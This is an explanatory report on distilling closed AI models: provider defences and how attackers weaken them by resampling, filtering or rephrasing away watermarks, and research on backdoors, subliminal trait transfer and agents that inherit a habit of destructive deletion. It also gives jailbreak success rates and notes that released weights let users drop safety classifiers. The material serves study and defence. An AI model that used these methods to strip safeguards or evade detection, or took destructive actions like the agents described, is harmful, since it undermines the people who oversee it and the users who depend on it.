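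According to SecureWorld, the advisory suggests reducing the depth of reasoning, taking a different but correct route to the answer, or varying the style. CyberInsider adds that providers could send suspicious requests to a weaker model. A different correct solution does little harm to an honest customer flagged by mistake, but it may not hinder a follower much either, since a student model can learn from that solution too. Switching to a weaker model harms both the customer and the follower.

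Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. An honest customer whose account is banned will complain, and the provider can investigate, but one who gets shallow answers may just decide that the model isn't very good. If the provider in the earlier example acted on every alarm, it would secretly give worse answers to 999 honest accounts to reach 99 extractors. That is a strong reason to wait for several kinds of evidence, but extractors collect more good answers the longer the provider waits.

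The agencies say providers should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of any changes. To do so, a provider has to recognise these users, but an evaluator sending thousands of similar questions about one ability looks a lot like an extractor. If the provider mistakes an evaluator for an extractor, the evaluator may publish scores for a model that ordinary customers never use. SecureWorld notes that now that the recommendation is public, any heavy user might wonder whether the provider is secretly giving them worse answers.

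Followers also watch for altered answers. The agencies report that Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of what they collect. If a provider alters its answers enough to damage a student model, followers may therefore notice.

Anthropic appears to have used altered data already. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) cites leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which showed that the API silently added made-up tool definitions to the system prompt. Anyone who trained a model on recorded sessions would have risked teaching it these false definitions.

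### Antidistillation sampling

Most proposals for altering outputs apply to every customer, so the provider doesn't have to identify the extractors. The best known is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025. It changes how the provider's model chooses each token so that the text remains useful to a reader but becomes worse training data.

Let v be the value of a token to a student, meaning how much a small training step on that token would reduce the student's loss on some task. The provider replaces the teacher's probability p for each possible token with one proportional to

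p × exp(−λv)

where λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0, nothing changes. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their values are 1, 0 and −1. At λ = 1, the probabilities become about 18%, 29% and 53%. The teacher now usually picks the token that would make the student worse.

The provider can't see the follower's student, so it estimates v with its own small model, called a proxy student. Calculating v separately for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long, so the method shifts the proxy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task and checks which tokens become more likely. Training on those tokens would also make a student worse at the task, so the teacher uses them more often.

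The teacher's own answers also get worse. Libon and colleagues report a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy for a 40% drop in the student's. Some of the damage is obvious to a reader. In one example, a solution to a word problem about a spaceship starts sensibly and then repeats the word "raiding" over and over.

Javaheri and colleagues tested whether the damage to the student lasts. They used a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters and a student with 0.5 billion. They applied the defence at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. A teacher that normally solved 70 of 100 problems would solve 63, 49 or about 10.

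Students trained on the altered answers did worse than one trained on normal answers, as intended. After all of them went through RL, the gap almost disappeared at the two lower strengths of the defence, and those students still did better than one trained with RL alone. At the highest strength, the handicap remained, but Javaheri and colleagues attribute this to the teacher having become very bad. A provider couldn't sell such a model. The researchers think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product.

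The result makes sense because RL can build on occasional successes, and a student that a defence has only made less reliable will still succeed sometimes. The test covered only one small teacher and an even smaller student, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a leading model. It is better evidence that a score measured straight after distillation can overstate the protection, since followers routinely train their models further.

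### How to judge whether a defence works

Libon and colleagues argue that the attacker must be specified before anyone can say whether a defence has been broken. They describe an attacker by its query budget (the number of requests it can make), its data budget (the number of different prompts it has) and its interface profile (what the API lets it send and what it gets back). They place no limit on the attacker's own computing, including filtering and training, because the provider can't restrict it.

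Most studies have assumed that the attacker asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Suppose a follower has 5,000 prompts, and a defence reduces the share of usable answers from 80% to 40%. With 5,000 requests, the follower gets 2,000 usable answers instead of 4,000, so the defence looks effective. With 20,000 requests, it can ask each question four times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one usable answer per question is

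1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%,

which gives about 4,350 questions with usable answers. The defence has raised the follower's bill without reducing its training set. This may still be worthwhile if requests are expensive or the provider limits them. Separating the two budgets also makes sense because good prompts are often harder to obtain than more answers to the same prompts.

Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling and found that an attacker could weaken it without a large budget. Their attacker had 5,231 school mathematics problems and one request for each. Deleting repetitive passages from the answers before training significantly raised the student model's accuracy. The researchers warn that companies and regulators might rely on a defence tested only against an unrealistically passive attacker, and that this false confidence could do more harm than having no defence.

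Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, make the attacker's response part of the analysis. They treat the problem as a game between a provider and a student. Let t be the teacher's normal distribution of answers, r the one the provider releases, and s the mixture the student effectively trains on after giving some answers more weight than others. The provider chooses r to make the average value of the student's training data as low as possible, and the student chooses s to make it as high as possible. Neither has a free choice:

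Σ r(y) ln( r(y) / t(y) ) ≤ ε  and  Σ s(y) ln( s(y) / r(y) ) ≤ ρ

The first limit keeps the released answers close to the teacher's normal ones, so they remain useful to customers. The second accounts for the student being able to select only from answers it has received. Allouah and colleagues prove that the student's best response is to weight each answer by exp(ηv), where η depends on the student's limit. The provider's best response to a given student is to multiply each answer's probability by exp(−λv). Antidistillation sampling approximates this token by token.

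They also propose a cheaper defence, called Product-of-Experts. It assumes that an answer is most valuable to a student when the teacher finds it much more likely than the proxy student does. Putting that into the formula gives

r ∝ t^(1−λ) × q^λ

where q is the proxy's probability. If the teacher gives the right next step a probability of 90%, the proxy gives it 10%, and only one wrong step is possible, then at λ = 0.5 the released model chooses between them equally. The defence therefore costs the most where the teacher knows something the proxy doesn't, which is often what customers are paying for.

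Allouah and colleagues tested both defences with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. The "passive" student trained on all the answers equally, and the "adaptive" one gave more weight to the answers it found most valuable:

| Test and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
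| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered a passive student's score by 23 points and the teacher's by 5, but it lowered an adaptive student's score by only about 5. Product-of-Experts did slightly better at much lower cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rated the Product-of-Experts reasoning as easier to follow, and its ratings roughly agreed with a human's on a sample of 30 traces.

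These results are more favourable than the Oxford ones, because both defences kept some effect against a student that adapted. On MATH, the teacher lost only a point or two. But the student could only reweight answers it already had, so Allouah and colleagues call the leakage they measured a lower bound and conclude that strong distillation remains difficult to stop. They also measured the students before any RL. The Oxford experiment gives reason to doubt that the remaining gap would last through RL, though neither group has tested this with Product-of-Experts students.

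### Watermarks and fingerprints

Some defences are meant to show afterwards that copying took place, without affecting the student's performance. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to its model's text. In a well-known 2023 design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret rule marks part of the vocabulary as "green" at each position, depending on the previous token. The software then slightly raises the logits of the green tokens. Readers don't notice the change, but someone who knows the rule can count the green tokens.

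Suppose half the vocabulary is green. Ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. The chance of such text containing at least 140 is about one in 100 million.

A student trained on watermarked answers may also favor green tokens, but less strongly. If 52% of its tokens are green, 200 tokens are far too few to detect the watermark. In 16,000 tokens, however, the student would produce about 8,320 green ones, five standard deviations more than the 8,000 expected without a watermark. Generating that much text costs almost nothing, so a provider could test any model a follower releases.

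Other researchers, some of whom worked on antidistillation sampling, have proposed fingerprints for the same purpose. These are patterns placed in a teacher model's outputs so that the provider can recognise models trained on them. Anthropic also uses "fingerprinting" to mean recognising suspicious behaviour in API traffic.

A follower that suspects a watermark can have another model rephrase the answers before training on them. Javaheri and colleagues note that rephrasing often destroys watermarks. A watermark that survived would be better evidence of training than a count of exchanges, but it would not show who had collected the outputs. The provider would also find it only after the follower had trained its model.

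### One answer or many

Javaheri and colleagues think that defences applied to each response, whatever its subject, probably can't stop distillation. A researcher who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a follower who wants to train a model on proofs. If the provider leaves steps out, the response is less useful to both, and the researcher may switch to a competitor whose model is less protected but more helpful.

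They are more hopeful about defences that compare many requests and act while a campaign is under way. Such defences could also catch a follower that uses a closed model to grade its own model's answers. A grade may be a single word, which leaves no reasoning to hide and little text to alter. The same defences would help against other misuse that depends on large numbers of requests, such as automated searches for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

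The public record suggests that this kind of detection often comes late. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but still counted more than 13 million exchanges in the campaign. A provider that acts sooner has less evidence and will make more mistakes. Javaheri and colleagues call real-time detection across accounts an important problem for future research, and don't offer a working system.

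Safeguards for a particular subject avoid some of these difficulties, because the provider can accept worse service in a narrow area where misuse would be especially harmful. Fable 5 refuses many cybersecurity requests from anyone, so Anthropic doesn't need to identify those from a follower. These safeguards reportedly led Zhipu to give up on Fable. Only Anthropic has described this case, but it says Zhipu's employees expressly chose their next targets because they judged the safeguards weaker. That is more convincing evidence than a drop in traffic alone.

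A subject filter can also block people with good reasons to ask. Hugging Face's staff ran into safeguards of this kind when they tried to analyse the attack on their company. Nor does a filter protect abilities that the provider wants to sell to everyone, such as ordinary programming, and most of the reported campaigns targeted these abilities.

Zhipu kept collecting cybersecurity answers by switching to another American company's leading model, and it used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic's safeguard protected Fable, but how much it slowed Zhipu depends on how much worse the other model's answers were for training than Fable's.

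## Which safeguards and hidden traits carry over to the copy

The safeguards that led Zhipu to give up on Fable would not exist in a model trained on Fable's outputs. A student model may inherit its teacher's abilities, refusals, and unintended traits. Abilities can spread to subjects that the training data barely covers, but a student mostly has to see refusals to learn them. Some unintended traits pass through seemingly unrelated data, at least when the teacher and student started out as the same model.

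### Safeguards outside the model

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but extra safeguards block certain high-risk requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it directly only to vetted people and organisations. The two differ only in the software and rules around the model, which a student can't learn from Fable's answers. Identity checks and account bans don't carry over either. A follower can build its own classifiers, but once it releases its model's weights, anyone who runs them can leave the classifiers out.

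Some safeguards leave no visible trace in the outputs. When a request to Fable 5 touched on certain topics, Anthropic had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it instead. A follower who saved that exchange would have an ordinary Opus answer to train on. The student model would learn to answer such questions about as well as Opus does, but would not learn to pass them to another model.

A system prompt can also make a model safer without changing its weights. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. A student trained on claude.ai conversations might copy the better answers, but a follower using the API would normally get answers generated without that prompt.

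### Refusals have to be in the training data

A refusal is text, so a student model can learn it from the teacher like any other answer. But followers have little reason to keep refusals. Suppose a follower sends the teacher 100,000 programming tasks, and the teacher refuses 200 because they look like requests for malware. If the follower keeps only programs that pass their tests, it discards all 200 refusals.

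Training on harmless answers can even weaken the student's existing refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 on the Alpaca data, the answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 described earlier. The share of their harmful test requests that received fully harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

Followers can also add their own refusals. DeepSeek trained a reward model to score the safety of R1's answers. Anthropic reports that accounts it traced to DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use Claude's answers to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics, a restriction that Claude doesn't have.

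In February 2026, Anthropic said that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards, and in September it said that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. Neither publication describes a test. The claim must be true of classifiers and account bans, but whether the copied model refuses harmful requests depends on which of the original's answers its developer keeps for training and how much safety training the developer does.

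### Dangerous abilities from harmless answers

Anthropic also said in September that a model distilled from a leading one can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity, even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to the distilled model acquiring general reasoning ability, which is useful for almost any task. It cites its own research but gives no experimental design or figures.

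Anthropic's August Risk Report describes an experiment that may be part of the same research. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts of real Claude use to test its defences. One defence summarises the reasoning trace, and another uses a small model to paraphrase remarks of 50 to 500 tokens that Claude writes between tool calls. With the defences on, students gained clearly less on coding and cyber tests, while the biology results were mixed. This implies that undefended transcripts improved cyber ability. But ai.rud.is doesn't give the size of the gains or the share of the transcripts that dealt with cybersecurity or biology, so it can't confirm the September claim.

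The closest experiment with published figures concerns chemistry. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open-weight models on a closed model's answers to harmless chemistry questions and then tested them on eight tasks about chemical weapons. They measured the share of the gap that the student closed:

(student after training − student before) / (teacher without safeguards − student before)

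A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed about 40% of the gap between its original score and its teacher's. For example, a student that scored 2 before training and 3 after it would have closed 40% of the gap to a teacher that scored 4.5. This version of Llama already complied with harmful requests before the training, so the result concerns only ability.

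The result supports Anthropic's general point that harmless answers can improve a dangerous ability, but answers about general science or engineering helped much less than answers about closely related chemistry. If the same holds for biology, exchanges that say little about biology would help a student model less than Anthropic's wording suggests. But the experiment used a much older Claude model as the teacher and did not test reasoning traces from a newer one.

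The 40% is also an imprecise measure of real danger. An AI model graded the answers. It agreed with human experts 88% of the time about which of two answers was better, but it caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers deliberately inserted. In chemistry, a single mistake can ruin a procedure. Four of the six researchers worked at Anthropic, so this is not an independent check on the company's claims.

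### Weak safeguards in followers' models

DeepSeek's models have shown weak safeguards in outside tests. In September 2025, CAISI reported that R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

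In January 2025, Cisco researchers tried to jailbreak several models with the same 50 harmful prompts. They succeeded every time with DeepSeek R1, 96% of the time with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26% with OpenAI's o1-preview. These results don't show that distillation weakened R1's safeguards, because how much safety training a developer does could explain differences this large. Meta is not among the companies accused of copying closed models, and OpenAI built both GPT-4o and o1-preview.

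### Subliminal learning

Removing harmful text from the training data doesn't always stop a student model from inheriting a harmful trait. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher model from data that seems unrelated to the trait.

Researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers in the right format, then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of them. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. VentureBeat reports that the effect also appeared when the original model produced code or reasoning traces instead of numbers.

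Harmful traits carried over too. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had begun giving malicious answers after training on insecure code, and also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output. The student gave malicious answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of a normal teacher.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. Students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, for example, did not pick up animal preferences from GPT-4.1 nano's numbers. A simplified version of a proof by Cloud and colleagues shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student, and let d be the list of differences between their weights. For any prompt, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight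 changes. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the learning rate. To see whether this step goes towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the prompt is about. The change that made the teacher prefer owls is part of d, so training on numbers may reproduce some of it. If the two models have different base models, the approximation fails because d is large and the same weight may have unrelated functions in each. Even with a shared base model, the proof covers only a single small step, so the evidence that traits survive a full training run comes from the experiments.

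### Agents that learned to delete

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) looked for the same effect in agents that use tools. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks in which the right action was to delete something, such as a spammer's account. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs, such as reading files and generating reports. The researchers dropped every plan that named a destructive tool or contained any of 25 word patterns, such as "delet", "purg" and "wipe". They then trained a fresh copy of the Llama model on the rest.

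They tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could choose destructive actions or safer ones like archiving. Its first choice was destructive 35.5% of the time, versus 1.2% for the original model. The student only wrote a plan in this test, so it didn't delete anything. In a second test, the agent's tool calls changed a simulated system, and it could investigate before acting.

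Dang and colleagues also trained students on plans from two harmless teachers. One had learned random harmless tasks. The other had learned the original 150 tasks with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one:

| What the teacher had learned | Destructive first choice in a plan | Simulated episodes that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher (original model) | 1.2% | 6.4% |
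| Random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| The 150 tasks with reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| The 150 tasks with destructive actions | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The 16.4% shows that part of the effect in the first test did not come from a preference for deletion. The teachers wrote very short plans, and students that imitated them committed to an action immediately, sometimes a destructive one. The second test separates the two effects better. In that test, the student of the deletion-prone teacher caused destruction at least three times as often as either control.

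The size of the effect is very uncertain. In three repetitions with different random seeds, the students' first choice was destructive 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the time. The researchers had another AI model check the filtered plans for destructive intent, and it removed one of the 1,200. Retraining without that plan raised the 8.8% figure to 27.8%. The students usually obeyed when a task explicitly prohibited deletion, so the trait mainly affected what they did when they had no such rule.

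Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the trait. One possibility is the filter, which removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans and in one repetition left plans for only 22 of the 60 prompts. The set of remaining prompts could contain a pattern that no single plan shows. But the filter removed few of the larger Qwen teachers' plans, and their students still became more destructive.

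### Backdoors and benchmark knowledge

A trait that appears only under certain conditions seems much less likely to pass through text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen and Gemma teachers a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. These teachers refused to help at least 99% of the time when a prompt contained certain words. Students trained on the teachers' text, either number sequences or answers to ordinary instructions, refused at most 3% of prompts containing the trigger. But students trained on the teachers' full probabilities for the ordinary instructions refused between 19% and 85.5% of such prompts, even though their training data had no examples of the backdoor.

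Dang and colleagues found something similar when they trained a teacher model to delete things only after a trigger phrase. Its students did not acquire this behavior, though the teacher had learned it less strongly than the ordinary deletion behavior.

Ordinary refusals are conditional too. A model that refuses to write malware may answer every other programming question normally, so a student trained on those other answers learns little about the refusal. Mansurov and colleagues did not test this, but their result fits the view that followers who collect only useful text will mostly not copy the teacher's refusals.

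Knowledge of a benchmark passed through text more easily. The researchers trained a teacher on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and had it generate number sequences. A 600-million-parameter Qwen student trained on those sequences scored 56.3% on ARC questions that the teacher had not seen in training, up from 50.0%. A student trained on number sequences from an ordinary teacher scored 47.4%. On GPQA, the same comparison gave 29.8% and 28.3%, a difference of three questions out of 198, so the GPQA result is much weaker evidence. The ARC result means that a student's benchmark score can rise because of what its teacher was trained on, even if the student's own training data contains no benchmark questions.

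### Students with a different base model

Subliminal learning mainly requires the teacher and student to share a base model. A Chinese lab that trains its own base model on Claude's answers doesn't meet that condition, so Claude's hidden preferences are unlikely to reach Qwen or Kimi through unrelated text. The student can still copy any habit visible in the answers, such as a confident tone or a tendency to act without checking.

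There is little evidence on whether traits carry over when the teacher and student come from different model families. Mansurov and colleagues used only students from the same family as their teacher. Dang and colleagues trained a Qwen student on plans from the deletion-prone Llama teacher, and its rate of destructive first choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. But they did not train a Qwen student on a harmless teacher's plans for comparison, and training on such plans had raised the Llama student's rate by 15 points. In a smaller experiment with 20 tasks about file permissions, a Llama teacher had learned to use the command chmod first. Its Qwen student did so 45% of the time, up from zero. This is some evidence that a habit can pass between families, but this experiment had no Qwen control either.

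The risk is clearer for developers who build on the same open-weight model. If one developer fine-tunes Qwen and another trains a copy of the same Qwen model on the fine-tuned model's outputs, an unsafe habit could pass from the first model to the second even if both developers have checked the data. Dang and colleagues therefore recommend testing how the teacher and student models behave in ambiguous situations.

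### Models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT

Giving the wrong name is the inherited trait that outsiders notice most easily. A language model can't look up who built it, so it gives whatever name its training or system prompt has made most likely. If the developer hasn't trained it to give the right name, it may give one that often appeared next to "I am" in its training data.

Other models besides DeepSeek's V3 have made this mistake. In December 2023, xAI's Grok refused a request, citing OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, said that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that the company had picked some up by accident. The same month, users found that Google's Gemini Pro sometimes identified itself in Chinese as Ernie, Baidu's chatbot. Training on text collected from the web could explain both mistakes.

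If a model names itself correctly, that is no evidence that its developer avoided distillation. The developer can replace "Claude" with its own model's name throughout the transcripts in seconds, or add a few hundred examples in which the model introduces itself correctly. Asking a model its name is therefore most likely to miss a company that distils on purpose and cleans its data carefully.

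## How far followers lag, and how much of their progress comes from closed models

Several of the companies accused of distillation have released models that score about as well as closed models only a few months older. This lag is fairly easy to measure, though the result depends on the test. Working out how the followers caught up is much harder.

### How to compute a lag

One way to measure a follower's lag is to count the days from when a closed model first matched or beat the follower's score on a test to the follower's release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

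The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. The average lag over time is therefore longer than the lag at release. If a new open-weight model comes out every 60 days and each is 60 days behind at release, the lag runs from 60 to 120 days and averages 90.

Scores are also noisy, so a small difference may mean nothing. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, scored 128.05 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-4o had scored 128.42 in May and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.00 in June. Epoch AI rates Llama as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, which makes the lag zero. Raschka gets a lag of 71 days, which is the time between the releases of GPT-4o and Llama.

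Measuring the lag also requires a rule for choosing the starting date. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 from 7 August until a better one replaces it on 18 November, and an open-weight model scoring 150 comes out on 18 February. Closed models first reached that level 195 days before the open-weight release, but the best closed model was still at that level 92 days before it. Raschka counts from the first date. Epoch AI's newer method uses the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, which gives a shorter lag.

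### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI has published two averages for general ability. The October 2025 average covers models released since January 2023, and the May 2026 average covers the first five months of 2026. CAISI measured the general ability of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the latter in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

Other estimates cover narrower abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the results of testing models on hacking tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test in which models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled.

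| Published | Models and ability | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best open-weight models, general | 3.5 months (90% range 1.1–5.3) | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general | 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 months | CAISI |
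| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4–7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Best open-weight models, furniture assembly | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December | Raschka |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, general | 175 days at release | Raschka |

Epoch AI's averages, rounded to three and four months, are weak evidence that the gap grew, because the first has a wide range and Epoch AI changed its method before calculating the second. The four-month average also depends on how Epoch AI allowed for noise. In May, it repeatedly resampled its benchmark results, recalculated the index, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring a strictly higher score would have raised the average to six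 months.

All these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they leave out followers that keep their weights private. Alibaba, for example, releases many open-weight models but keeps its best ones closed.

In cybersecurity, the lag depends on how long the task is. On 70 AISI tasks that each test a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on company networks, which require a long chain of steps, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. In its earlier tests, open-weight models from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind closed models.

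The closed models then improved suddenly in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made what AISI describes as some of the largest gains it has seen. In July, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in one simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But by December, Moonshot's next model had matched the closed model Mythos 5 on three new networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot had released its model's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out in June.

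In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) also put the gap at about five months. They say that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. Barry's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 may be consistent with theirs. If Barry counted back from October, when the estimate came out, the gap began in March or April, close to when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

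### Why the estimates differ

The choice of test can change the measured lag by half a year. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing any results.

CAISI combines its tests with a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

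1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ)).

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results and rescales them so that every 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

V4 Pro's weaknesses showed up mostly on tests that developers can't easily train for. It scored 97% on a set of mathematics problems where Opus 4.6 scored 92%, and the two were almost level on GPQA. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

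The same pattern holds across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026. Open-weight models first passed a given score roughly 4 to 6 months after closed models did on public tests, and 8 to 10 months after on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to public tests, or fail to remove test questions from their training data. Part of the difference could also come from the testing itself, because people who run private tests often use outside hosts to keep the questions from the developer, and some hosts run open-weight models badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on its own rented chips and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

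Old benchmarks are also a poor guide because the best models can run out of room to improve on them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing all models on one fixed set, because each benchmark suits models of a particular era. Once the best closed model scores 98% on a test, a follower can match it there while the closed model pulls further ahead on harder tasks.

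Measuring the lag between releases also leaves out how long each company holds back a finished model. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) that Z.ai probably needs only days to release a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. If a closed developer takes three months to release a finished model, and a follower takes a week and releases its own four months later, the closed model was finished almost seven months before the follower's. Lambert considers this difference in release delays the most important reason Chinese developers appear so close, since they can keep improving their scores while the American companies test.

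### Keeping up with a tenth of the computation

Followers also have much less computation than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI considered three ways a company could make up for a tenfold gap: inventing better methods, replicating other companies' methods, and training on their models' outputs. These help a smaller company catch up only if it benefits more than the larger one. If both become twice as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

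Epoch AI doubts that smaller companies innovate faster. Many of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of chips. Testing risky ideas takes a lot of computation, and some improvements give their full benefit only in very large models. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. However, a shortage of chips may push a company to try risky ideas, and DeepSeek invented GRPO and a form of attention that saves memory.

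Replication helps more, as the quick responses to o1 suggest, but large companies can also copy small ones, especially when the small ones publish their weights. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more computation on experiments than on final training runs, so even with copying, they evidently still have to find out what works.

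That leaves training on rivals' outputs, which Epoch AI considers the most convincing of the three explanations. The R1 student models described earlier needed several times less pretraining computation by one benchmark and hundreds of times less by another. Epoch AI adds two examples that cover a wider range of abilities:

- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation saved.
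- OpenAI's mini models respond so quickly that they probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. People still preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

From this, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the computation needed by a factor of several, but less than ten. Smaller models distilled from R1 lost more ability than larger ones, and distilled models often do worse outside the benchmarks they were tuned for. The mini models are also a favourable example, because OpenAI has full access to their teacher models.

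A saving of less than tenfold could still matter a great deal. Suppose a follower's chips and methods together improve enough to multiply its effective computation by ten each year. A fourfold saving would then be worth

12 × log₁₀(4) ≈ 7 months.

If that follower were four months behind and lost the saving without replacing it, it would end up about eleven months behind.

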